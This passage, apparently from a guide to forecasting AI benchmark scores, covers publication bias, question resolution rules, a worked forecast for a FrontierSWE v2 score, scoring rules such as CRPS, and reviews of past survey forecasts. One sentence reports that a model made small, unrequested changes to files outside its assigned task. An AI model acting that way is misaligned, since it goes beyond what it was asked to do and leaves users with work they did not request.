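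| Every score of 68% or more, and half of those below | 82% | 71.4% |
| Every score up to 76%, and half of those above | 92% | 69.2% |

The last row could represent a developer whose published scores understate its progress because it sometimes withholds signs of a dangerous capability or cancels its strongest models.

A forecaster should check whether past scores already contain the bias. If a developer has always published only its better results, the trend in its published scores can be used to forecast the next one without correction, and adding 3.6 points would count the bias twice. If the past scores come from that developer but the question resolves on a score from a tester that publishes everything, the forecaster should subtract the bias.

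Omitting a benchmark score from a launch announcement can be evidence that the score is low. Suppose the developer hides half of its scores below 68% and leaves out 10% of higher scores for unrelated reasons, such as lack of time. Before the launch, the chance of a score below 68% is 37%. If the announcement omits the benchmark, that chance rises to 75%, and the expected score falls from 70% to about 66%. This adjustment matters when another tester may still publish a score. It doesn't apply to a benchmark that most developers have dropped, because its omission is weak evidence about the model.

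Scores on other benchmarks can help estimate the missing score, but not precisely. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fits a line across 34 models to predict GPQA Diamond scores from SWE-bench Verified scores. For a model with 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the line predicts 87.4% on GPQA Diamond, with a 95% interval of 16 points either way, which extends above 100%.

### What a question does with a missing score

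If a forecasting question keeps the old record when no new score is published, a missing score counts as no progress. Manifold's question about the top SWE-Bench Pro score works this way, because only scores on Scale AI's leaderboard count.

Other questions become void. In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. According to Epoch AI, the question had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April. When a question can become void, the forecaster should predict the score assuming someone publishes it, because the forecast counts only if someone does.

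A third kind of rule accepts another evaluator's score. That score may be lower because the test conditions differ, which probably explains the Center for AI Safety's lower SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.4. The forecaster should weight each source's likely score by the chance that the question will use it.

The table applies the rules to the developer who publishes only scores of 68% or more, when the existing record is 68%. It assumes that the other evaluator tests every model and gets the same scores as the developer.

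| If the score is missing | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old record | 68.0% | 70.0% | 77.7% | 20% |
| Annul the question | 69.0% | 72.9% | 79.2% | 32% |
| Use another evaluator's figure | 62.3% | 70.0% | 77.7% | 20% |

In this example, hiding scores below 68% has no effect on a question that still counts the old record, because those scores couldn't have beaten it. Withholding low scores matters much more for a question about one developer's next model. Cancellations and withheld high scores are a bigger risk for a frontier score.

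Some questions have no rule for what happens when the best models go untested. The survey's question about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, resolved at 1.13, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved that score on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The median forecast of 1.1 was close to the published score, but may therefore have been too low for what models could do.

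A resolver can also miss a score at first. Epoch AI changed the survey's result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. A forecaster should check whether a question allows such corrections, and for how long.

### The Cybench miss

Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. When AI Digest's survey opened, the best score was 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%.

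Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts expected developers to withhold high scores, reasoning that these would suggest a model could carry out cyberattacks and so attract unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this one of two main reasons the forecasts were wrong. The other is that respondents focused on the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

The expectation that developers would withhold scores probably doesn't explain most of the error. Pimpale and colleagues made no allowance for withheld scores when they forecast Cybench from trends alone, and their forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. Progress on the benchmark was much faster than the available data suggested.

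A forecaster would have to think it quite likely that a score would go unpublished before that possibility lowered the median forecast much. Suppose a forecaster had correctly expected a score of 82%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would publish it. Under a rule that keeps the old record if no new score is published, the median would fall only to about 80.6%. For the median to fall to 62%, the chance that nobody published would have to be 49%.

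For a frontier score to go unpublished, several developers may have to withhold their results. If three have similarly strong models and each has an independent 30% chance of withholding its score, the chance that all three do so is less than 3%. The true figure could be higher because they might all respond to the same government request or security scare, but it would still usually be far below 49%.

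Developers also have reasons to publish alarming results. Publishing a high score on a cybersecurity test advertises the model's ability and shows that the developer is looking for risks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's updated safety framework provides for public reports on capabilities and safeguards with each model launch. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Launch reports may still leave out the benchmark a forecaster cares about. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, for example, had no FrontierMath score.

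That system card did include Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between its best models. By 2026, saturation was a better reason than secrecy to expect developers to stop publishing Cybench scores.

### How much weight to give reticence

A developer's own record is the best place to start. If it has reported a benchmark for each of its last n flagship models, a simple estimate of the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 83% after four in a row. The forecaster should lower this estimate if the developer has criticised the benchmark, if scores on the benchmark are close to the ceiling, or if the developer's new model seems likely to fall behind a rival's. The forecaster should raise it if an evaluator has a record of testing new models quickly.

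For a frontier score due within a few months, a v of about 95% is reasonable if several leading developers still report the benchmark. It should be lower for a deadline a year away, since OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after only five months. The possibility that a developer will withhold a score for fear of revealing a dangerous capability should lower v by perhaps five percentage points, or more if the developer has already withheld similar scores or a government has asked it to. If a developer announces that it has stopped reporting a benchmark, v for its own scores should drop close to zero, and the forecast depends on whether anyone else will test its models.

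## A complete forecast worked through

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of engineering projects that models can work on for up to 20 hours. A forecaster in early December might want to predict the score of Anthropic's next Fable-class model on the same test. Published scores supply only some of the inputs, so the forecaster has to choose the rest by judgement. The values chosen here are illustrative.

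### Writing the question

A complete question might read:

> What will Anthropic's next Fable-class model score on version 2 of FrontierSWE? The question covers the first model that Anthropic makes generally available under the Fable name or as the successor to Fable 5.2 between 6 December 2026 and 30 June 2027. The score is the mean of five trials per task, averaged over all 34 tasks, at maximum effort in the benchmark's own harness. The model's public safeguards must be on, and work completed by a fallback model counts. The score comes from the public FrontierSWE leaderboard 30 days after the model's release. If the leaderboard has no score by then, one in Anthropic's launch materials counts if it meets the same conditions. If there is no such model or no such score, the question is void.

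The forecast needs the word "mean" because the leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five trials, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. It needs the sentence about safeguards because even one announcement can treat refusals differently from test to test. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored zero on a computer-use test wherever its safeguards intervened, while on most other tests an Opus model finished the blocked tasks.

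Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 10 weeks after that. Another release at the same pace would arrive in January or early February 2027, well before the deadline.

### The benchmark and its scores

FrontierSWE v2 dates from September 2026. Its tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a model to forecast the weather. Proximal, which built the benchmark, runs every model in its own minimal harness.

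A model can earn partial credit, so its score is an average mark, not the share of tasks it passes. Logits still work for rescaling the marks, but the usual formula for sampling error gives only an upper limit because partial marks vary less than passes and failures. With 34 tasks and an expected score of 79%, that limit is seven percentage points.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 56.3% for Fable 5.1, 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* adds 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison lacks OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score would be the first to add.

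Anthropic's September system card reports Proximal's earlier results for Fable 5.1 (57%), Opus 5 (52%), Fable 5 (48%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (32%). Fable 5.1's November score of 56.3% would round to 56%, not 57%, so Proximal may have rerun or regraded some tasks. The difference is small enough to suggest that the September and November scores are comparable.

### From two scores to a first projection

In logits, Fable 5.1's 56.3% is 0.25 and Fable 5.2's 69.9% is 0.84, a gain of 0.59. Another gain of that size would give 1.43, or 80.7%. If the next score scatters around this projection with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, an illustrative figure close to the one in *The Price of Intelligence*, the 10th percentile is

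σ(1.43 − 1.28 × 0.5) = 69%

and the 90th percentile is 89%.

A line through two scores always fits perfectly, so it gives no information about scatter, and two scores can't show whether a gain of 0.59 is typical. The scores are also uncertain. If each had an error of two points, the projection would have an error of about three points, even if the next gain were certain to equal the true size of the last one.

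Other models help, because several have a predecessor that Proximal tested on the same tasks.

| Earlier and later model | Scores | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 48% to 56.3% | 0.33 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 56.3% to 69.9% | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 52% to 62.3% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 32% to 65.5% | 1.39 |

The latest Fable gain is the largest of Anthropic's three, so expecting another just as large is probably too optimistic. The two Fable gains average 0.46, close to the Opus gain. Adding 0.46 to Fable 5.2's score gives 78.6%, two points below the first projection.

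The four gains have a standard deviation of 0.49 logits, which supports the choice of 0.5, but nearly all of that spread comes from OpenAI's one large jump. Anthropic's three gains differ by much less, so a forecaster who relied only on them would use a standard deviation below 0.2 and get a very narrow forecast.

The change in score from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 varied widely between benchmarks. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%, or 0.84 logits. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, thezvi lists a rise from 55.8% to 67.6%, or 0.50 logits. On ProgramBench, the score fell by 0.17 logits. Given this variation, a standard deviation of 0.5 logits is reasonable.

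A newer model can also score lower for reasons unrelated to skill. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored below Fable 5 at high effort. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was making small, unrequested changes to files outside the task, and the grader treats any such change as a failure. FrontierSWE v2 tests every model at maximum effort, so similar changes could lower a model's score there if the grading penalised them.

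The projection assumes that the next model arrives about as quickly as the last two. Between June and November, Fable's score rose by 0.18 logits a month. If the next release slipped to May 2027 and progress continued at that rate, the projection would be about 87%, before any allowance for flawed tasks. A late release would therefore justify a higher forecast, unless the delay suggests that development has slowed.

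### Adding a range of ceilings

Without an audit of FrontierSWE v2, a forecaster has to consider a wide range of ceilings. As an illustration, they might put 20% probability on a ceiling of 80%, 40% on 90% and 40% on 100%. A ceiling much below 80% is unlikely, because Fable 5.2 has already scored 69.9% and a model may lose only some of the marks on a flawed task that gives partial credit.

In the September results, 38% of Fable 5.1's trials scored above 80%, so high marks are possible on a good share of the tasks. Only 5% of trials failed outright. Raising those failures to the average of the other trials would add three points to the overall score, so most further progress has to come from raising partial marks. Nobody yet knows whether full marks are achievable on open-ended tasks such as decoding speech from brain recordings.

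With the average of the two Fable gains, the projection is 75.0% for a ceiling of 80%, 77.3% for 90%, and 78.6% for 100%.

Averaging the three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, gives the same result as the simulation recipe without its separate step for sampling error, which the published gains already include. The forecast is:

- 10th percentile: 68.3%
- median: 76.6%
- 90th percentile: 84.5%

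The forecast gives a 14% chance that the next Fable-class model scores below Fable 5.2, a 29% chance that it scores above 80%, and a 1.5% chance that it scores above 90%. The decimals help when comparing versions of the forecast, but the evidence supports only the rounded figures of 68%, 77% and 85%.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each alternative below changes one part of the forecast and leaves the rest alone.

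Refusals could lower the score if the benchmark gave no marks to trials in which the safeguards blocked a request. If that happened in 10% of trials, and those trials would otherwise have earned average marks, every percentile of the forecast would fall by a tenth. The 10% is illustrative. Fable 5.1 needed its fallback on 9% of Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, and Webtekno reports that Fable 5.2's filters trigger about 55% less often than Fable 5.1's. But FrontierSWE tasks are much longer, which gives the filters more chances to block a request.

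The share of episodes that use the fallback model could be far higher. When Anthropic ran teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes, although it handled under 1% of all turns. Scoring every affected episode as zero would have capped the score at 28%, while letting the fallback model take those turns presumably changed the score very little. ProgramBench is an extreme case, so the table below uses 30% as the high rate for FrontierSWE v2.

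**Harness.** The question specifies Proximal's harness. A score from Anthropic's own harness would probably be higher, by an illustrative 0.3 logits, which is about the gap between OpenAI's and the Center for AI Safety's scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Such gaps vary a great deal. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 were within 2.5 points of the public leaderboard's, with both using Claude Code as the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a provider's harness added 2.4 logits to Fable 5.2's score. A harness that let Fable split a 20-hour project among several agents might also add more than 0.3 logits.

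**Restricted variant.** Anthropic has released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 alongside Fable versions of the same models, so this forecast doesn't need the formula for a restricted model that may never appear. It only needs to estimate how much the public safeguards lower the score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of 0.21 logits. Zeeb attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened, and reports that Anthropic expected more precise safeguards to shrink it. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 further reduced unnecessary blocks. To allow for both improvements, this example gives Mythos an illustrative advantage of 0.1 logits.

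**Publication.** Anthropic has reported FrontierSWE v2 scores for two Fable releases in a row, so the simple rule for a developer's record gives a 75% chance of a third report. Proximal's public leaderboard could also provide a score, which raises the illustrative chance of publication to 90%. As written, the question is void if no score is published, which leaves the forecast unchanged as long as high and low scores are equally likely to go missing. The table includes two alternatives. In one, Fable 5.2's 69.9% stands if no new score is published. In the other, the question is still void without a score, but nobody publishes a score below 69.9%.

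In the remaining rows, the forecaster projects the score differently, by repeating the latest gain of 0.59 logits, assuming a ceiling of 100%, or adding a 15% chance of a jump one logit larger than expected. OpenAI's gain of 1.39 logits was about one logit larger than Fable's average.

| Change to the forecast (changed inputs are illustrative) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Change in median |
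|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.6% | 84.5% | – |
| Refusals score zero, 30% of trials affected | 47.8% | 53.6% | 59.1% | −23.0 |
| Refusals score zero, 10% of trials affected | 61.4% | 68.9% | 76.0% | −7.7 |
| Anthropic's own harness | 72.9% | 79.5% | 87.5% | +2.9 |
| Ceiling fixed at 100% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 87.5% | +2.0 |
| Latest gain repeated | 71.0% | 78.1% | 85.8% | +1.5 |
| 15% chance of a large jump | 69.1% | 77.5% | 86.8% | +0.9 |
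| Mythos variant counts | 70.0% | 77.5% | 85.5% | +0.9 |
| Scores below 69.9% never published | 72.4% | 77.5% | 85.0% | +0.9 |
| 10% chance of no score, old score stands | 68.8% | 75.9% | 84.1% | −0.7 |

The treatment of refusals matters most by a wide margin, and the choice of harness comes second. The forecaster can remove both uncertainties entirely by specifying the treatment and the harness in the question. Whether the Mythos variant counts hardly matters here, unlike in April, when Mythos Preview had no public counterpart.

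Apart from refusals, no change moves the median by more than three points, while the forecast's 80% interval is 16 points wide. Most of that width comes from not knowing how much better the next model will be, so evidence about that model would narrow the forecast more than a better estimate of the ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on FrontierSWE v2 would help a little, but an early score for the new Fable model on a similar benchmark, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, would help more.

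Changes in logits can be added together. A forecast of the most the next model can do would allow both the Mythos variant and Anthropic's own harness, which adds 0.4 logits and raises the median to about 81%. Changes that multiply the score, such as the refusal penalty, come after the logit changes.

### The same model on SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have much less room to rise, because Fable 5 had already scored 95% in June. The next Fable-class model will be three releases newer than Fable 5, so the forecaster can add three gains of 0.46 logits. If the highest publishable score is 98%, the projection is 97.2%, about two points above Fable 5's score. On FrontierSWE v2, with a ceiling of 100%, the same three gains raise Fable 5's 48% by nearly 31 points, to 78.6%. An illustrative forecast for SWE-bench Verified is a median of 97%, with a 10th percentile of 95% and a 90th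 percentile of 98%. The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone will publish a score. Anthropic's September system card has a section on SWE-Bench Pro and the multilingual and multimodal versions of SWE-bench, but none on SWE-bench Verified.

### A template for other forecasts

1. **Question.** "What will [model, or best eligible model] score on [benchmark, version and subset], with [harness, effort setting and number of attempts], according to [source] on [date]?" Add one sentence each on restricted models, refusals and missing scores.

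2. **Past scores.** List every score from the same version and harness, with its release date. Mark any that come from a different source.

3. **Expected gain.** Convert the scores to logits. For one developer's next model, average its last two or three gains. For a frontier score, use the gain per month between records.

4. **Spread.** Take the standard deviation of the gains, including those of other developers. With fewer than five gains, use at least 0.4 logits.

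5. **Ceiling.** Choose three possible ceilings and give each a probability. Repeat step 3 for each one, after dividing the past scores by the ceiling.

6. **Percentiles.** Run the simulation with these ceilings, projections and spread, leaving out sampling noise if the spread comes from published scores. For a frontier score, raise any result below the current record to the record. Then read off the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

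7. **Sensitivity.** Change one input at a time and record how far the median moves. If a choice of wording moves it by more than two points, go back to step 1 and settle that choice in the question.

8. **Record.** Save the date, the question, the inputs and the three percentiles before the result is known.

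## Scoring the forecast and finding the source of the error

When the result comes in, the forecaster can score the saved forecast. The distance from the median to the result is a useful first measure, but it doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was. If the result is 93%, a forecast with a median of 85% is much worse with a 90th percentile of 86% than with one of 94%.

### Grading a whole distribution

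The three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified from February 2026 make a useful test. One fixed the ceiling at 83.6%, one fixed it at 100%, and one was a mixture of four ceilings. Anthropic reported 93.9% in April. (Mythos 5 raised the record to 95.5% in June, which would make every grade below worse.)

Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside the forecaster's intervals. For N forecasts with lower ends l, upper ends u and results y, it is

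coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u)/N.

Over many questions, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the results. All three intervals missed the result of 93.9%, so coverage doesn't show how far off each one was. A forecaster can also game coverage, reaching exactly 80% by answering "0% to 100%" on eight of ten questions and giving an absurd range on the other two.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends a proper rule for intervals called the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside. The forecast with a ceiling of 100% had an interval from 76.9% to 91.7%, and the result fell 2.2 points outside it, so the score is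 14.8 + 10 × 2.2 = 36.8. This rule suits a forecaster who saved only three percentiles.

The logarithmic score uses the full distribution:

log score = −ln f(y),

where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the result. With density measured per percentage point, f(y) is roughly the probability of a one-point band around the result. The forecast with a ceiling of 100% gave that band about 2%, for a log score of 3.9. The mixture gave it about 0.4%, because only one of its ceilings, with a weight of 20%, made 93.9% at all likely. Its log score is 5.5. The forecast with a ceiling of 83.6% gave the band no probability, so its log score is infinite.

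An infinite penalty is harsh but appropriate for a forecast that gave zero probability to what then happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site avoids such penalties by adding a small amount of uniform probability to every forecast. A forecaster can do the same by giving 1% of the probability to a flat distribution from 0% to 100%, which would have reduced the penalty here from infinity to 9.2. Metaculus also reverses the sign, so higher log scores are better there.

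The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the same unit as the benchmark score, and for a forecast of a single number it is just the absolute error. With a simulation, the forecaster can skip the integral and calculate

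CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|,

where X and X′ are draws from the forecast. Suppose that five draws under a ceiling of 95% are 84, 88, 90, 92 and 93, and the result is 94. The draws are 4.6 points from the result on average. The average distance between draws, counting every ordered pair and each draw with itself, is 3.52. The CRPS is therefore 4.6 − 1.76 = 2.84 points. Someone who had forecast exactly 90 would have scored 4.

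| Forecast from February 2026 | 80% interval | Interval score | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling fixed at 83.6% | 82.0% to 83.4% | 106 | infinite | about 11 |
| Ceiling fixed at 100% | 76.9% to 91.7% | 37 | about 3.9 | about 6 |
| Mixture of ceilings | 79.9% to 88.9% | 59 | about 5.5 | about 8 |

The CRPS is usually the more practical choice for a simulated forecast. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) points out that a log score requires turning the draws into a smooth density, and that when the result lands in the tail, the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. The log score also works poorly when a forecast puts substantial probability on a single value, as a forecast for a frontier score may when it puts 13% on the existing record, because a density can't represent that probability. On a small benchmark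 such as FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 41 problems and therefore 42 possible scores, Gneiting and Raftery's advice would be to score the probability of each possible result instead of a density.

The CRPS has its own weakness near a ceiling, where a large error of judgement amounts to only a few points. A forecast of 97% for a result of 95% is off by two points, or 0.53 logits. Around a score of 50%, the same error in logits would be 13 points. A forecaster can convert forecasts and results to logits before averaging over several benchmarks, so that questions in the middle of the range don't dominate the average. The CRPS remains proper after this conversion.

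### How little one result shows

The forecast that ignored flawed tasks beat the mixture on every measure except coverage. This doesn't show that ignoring them is a good policy, because a year earlier forecasters had overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, and a lower ceiling would have helped them.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals will miss the result one time in five on average, so on five independent questions there is a 26% chance of two or more misses. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain only 60% of results still has a 34% chance of getting at least four of the five results inside the intervals. Telling the two forecasters apart with much confidence takes about 50 independent results, since the standard error of the share falling inside the intervals is then under six percentage points.

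Benchmark results are rarely independent, because one strong model can raise the record on several benchmarks in the same week. If the forecast errors on five benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.5, their average is only as informative as about 1.7 independent results (5/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were also positively correlated, so respondents who expected fast progress on one indicator tended to expect it on others. Metaculus usually gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments.

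### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, most of whom heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the respondents were probably more bullish about AI than most forecasters.

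Respondents could skip any question, and between 345 and 380 answered each of the five benchmark questions. The median forecast is the median of the respondents' medians. The last column covers only the 127 to 149 respondents per benchmark who also gave a valid 80% interval.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Listed after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
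| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The error was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13 on OSWorld, but the two errors were about the same size in logits (0.55 and 0.57) because SWE-bench Verified was nearer the top of its curve.

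Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected of 80% intervals. (The OSWorld share may have been calculated before that result was corrected from 66.3%.) However, the 684 intervals cover only five results, which makes them a far weaker test of calibration than intervals for 684 separate results. On SWE-bench Verified, most respondents who gave an interval had allowed for a score as low as 80.9%, so the overshoot was within their stated uncertainty. Respondents did much worse on the combined revenue of three AI companies, where only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

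Respondents' written reasons help explain the median forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified, they argued that coding suits reasoning models, that developers optimise specifically for this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Many forecast a score near 90%, where they expected saturation. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 80%.

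On OSWorld's computer-use tasks, optimists thought more engineering effort would remove most of the obstacles, while pessimists thought the tasks needed image understanding, which models lacked. But models can do much of OSWorld without a graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time.

RE-Bench respondents who forecast 1.2 or more expected developers to optimise heavily for such tasks, which give fast feedback. Most who forecast below 0.9 gave no argument, and one called their answer a naive guess. The benchmark's seven tasks have estimated maximum scores from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82, and a few forecasts exceeded that average. Those respondents may have disagreed with the estimates, but Epoch AI suspects they never considered a maximum.

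The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath was good partly by luck. The median was about 30 points too low among forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 points too high among those made afterwards, and pooling the two groups gave 40%. The later group also started from o3's score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own test, but the result came from Epoch AI's test, where o3 scored no more than 18.7%.

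Outdated starting scores also affected other questions. The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same gain in logits from 45%, their median would have been 71% instead of 62%, removing nearly half of the error. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from 55% because the organisers added o3's score only several weeks after the survey opened. The outdated score should have lowered the median forecast, which was still too high.

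The survey offers little evidence about which kind of forecaster to trust. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th of 413, had his worst result relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third, overestimated the scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

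### Metaculus, and the forecasts for 2026

Metaculus asked the same FrontierMath question as the survey. In February 2025, its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, with the middle half of their distribution between 52.0% and 78.5%. The result, 40.7%, was 25 points below the median. That is at about the 10th percentile if the distribution was roughly normal, so the forecast was poor but not absurd. All of these forecasters could have seen o3's score of 24%, and they overshot by more than the survey's later respondents did.

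The Metaculus median of 64.6% for Humanity's Last Exam looks just as far off. The score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was 38.3%, at about the 7th percentile of the forecast, but the question didn't specify which source would resolve it. Two large overshoots in the same year, by groups of about 15 people, are weak evidence that Metaculus forecasts tend to be too high. In an early snapshot of Metaculus questions copied from the survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 77.3%, nearly four points too low, but it came from only four forecasters.

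Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low so far. Once a record score passes a forecaster's median, we know that forecast was too low, even before the year ends.

In a survey that closed in December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best score by the end of 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14%, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. According to a reader's comment on the survey, the set had only 15 problems, and the top four models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so sampling error may explain some of the gap, but a median forecast of about two problems was still very cautious for a year of progress.

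The institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May. It asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate and gave a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) forecast 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The starting value was therefore out of date before the survey closed, much as had happened when OpenAI announced o3.

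In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 in 2026. That was 15 points above the record at the time, Gemini 3 Pro's 154, and in line with the recent trend. The record reached 174 in November, five points above the forecast. Epoch AI has since revised Gemini 3 Pro's score to about 153, but that change is too small to explain the miss.

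Cotra also expected about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June, so the forecast was slightly too low. About 43% of the problems in the January version had errors, so 80% was almost certainly out of reach on that version, and the forecast would have been much too high without the correction.

Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured at all. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. Cotra gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer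 than eight hours. METR has since changed its tasks, which makes both forecasts hard to grade.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be fully scored until the year is over. The forecasts that can already be graded are a biased sample, because a forecast is known to be too low once a score passes it, but can't be confirmed as too high until the deadline.

### Sorting an error into its causes

A grade measures the size of a forecast's error, but to improve the next forecast, the forecaster also needs to know which input was wrong. The following procedure changes one input at a time to find out.

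1. List the models that should have counted and check that each has a score from the resolution source. If a strong model is missing, estimate its score. The difference is the error due to publication.
2. Find the best score under the eligibility rule that the forecast assumed. If the question used another rule, the difference between the two scores is the error due to eligibility.
3. Compare the harness, attempts, effort setting and benchmark version behind the result with those behind the past scores. Use a model tested under both sets of conditions to convert one to the other. This gives the error due to the choice of run.
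4. Put the best current estimate of the ceiling into the forecast, change nothing else and see how far the median moves.
5. Attribute the remainder to ability. If the Epoch Capabilities Index also beat or missed its trend, general progress was probably the reason. If it didn't, models improved by an unusual amount on this benchmark in particular.

The order affects the answer a little, since a given change in logits changes the score by fewer points near the ceiling. Rounded figures are precise enough.

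The forecast overshot the 2025 SWE-bench Verified score by 7.1 points. Publication and eligibility explain little or none of this error, because developers reported the benchmark prominently and the survey accepted unreleased models.

Part of the error came from the choice of run, because the 71.7% listed for o3 was a best-of-five score. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 logits. The best single-attempt score was 62% in December 2024 and 70% by May. If o3's single-attempt score was already about 70%, the same gain gives 87%, so the choice of run added only one point of error. Starting from 62% gives 82.5%, but 62% probably understates what o3 could do in a single attempt.

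The ceiling may matter more. With an effective ceiling of 92%, the same gain from 71.7% leads to 83.8%, four points lower. Combining that ceiling with a starting score of 70% gives 83.0%, leaving two points of error that ability could explain. This probably overstates the ceiling's effect, because many respondents had already allowed for saturation around 90%. Respondents are unlikely to have overestimated general ability, since the forecasts for the other four benchmarks were accurate or too low.

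A second forecast went wrong in the same way. AI 2027, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a benchmark score of 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the starting score as 72%, presumably o3's best-of-five figure, and the actual best as 74.5%. The real gain was probably larger than these figures suggest, because the scenario started from a best-of-five score and the result came from single attempts.

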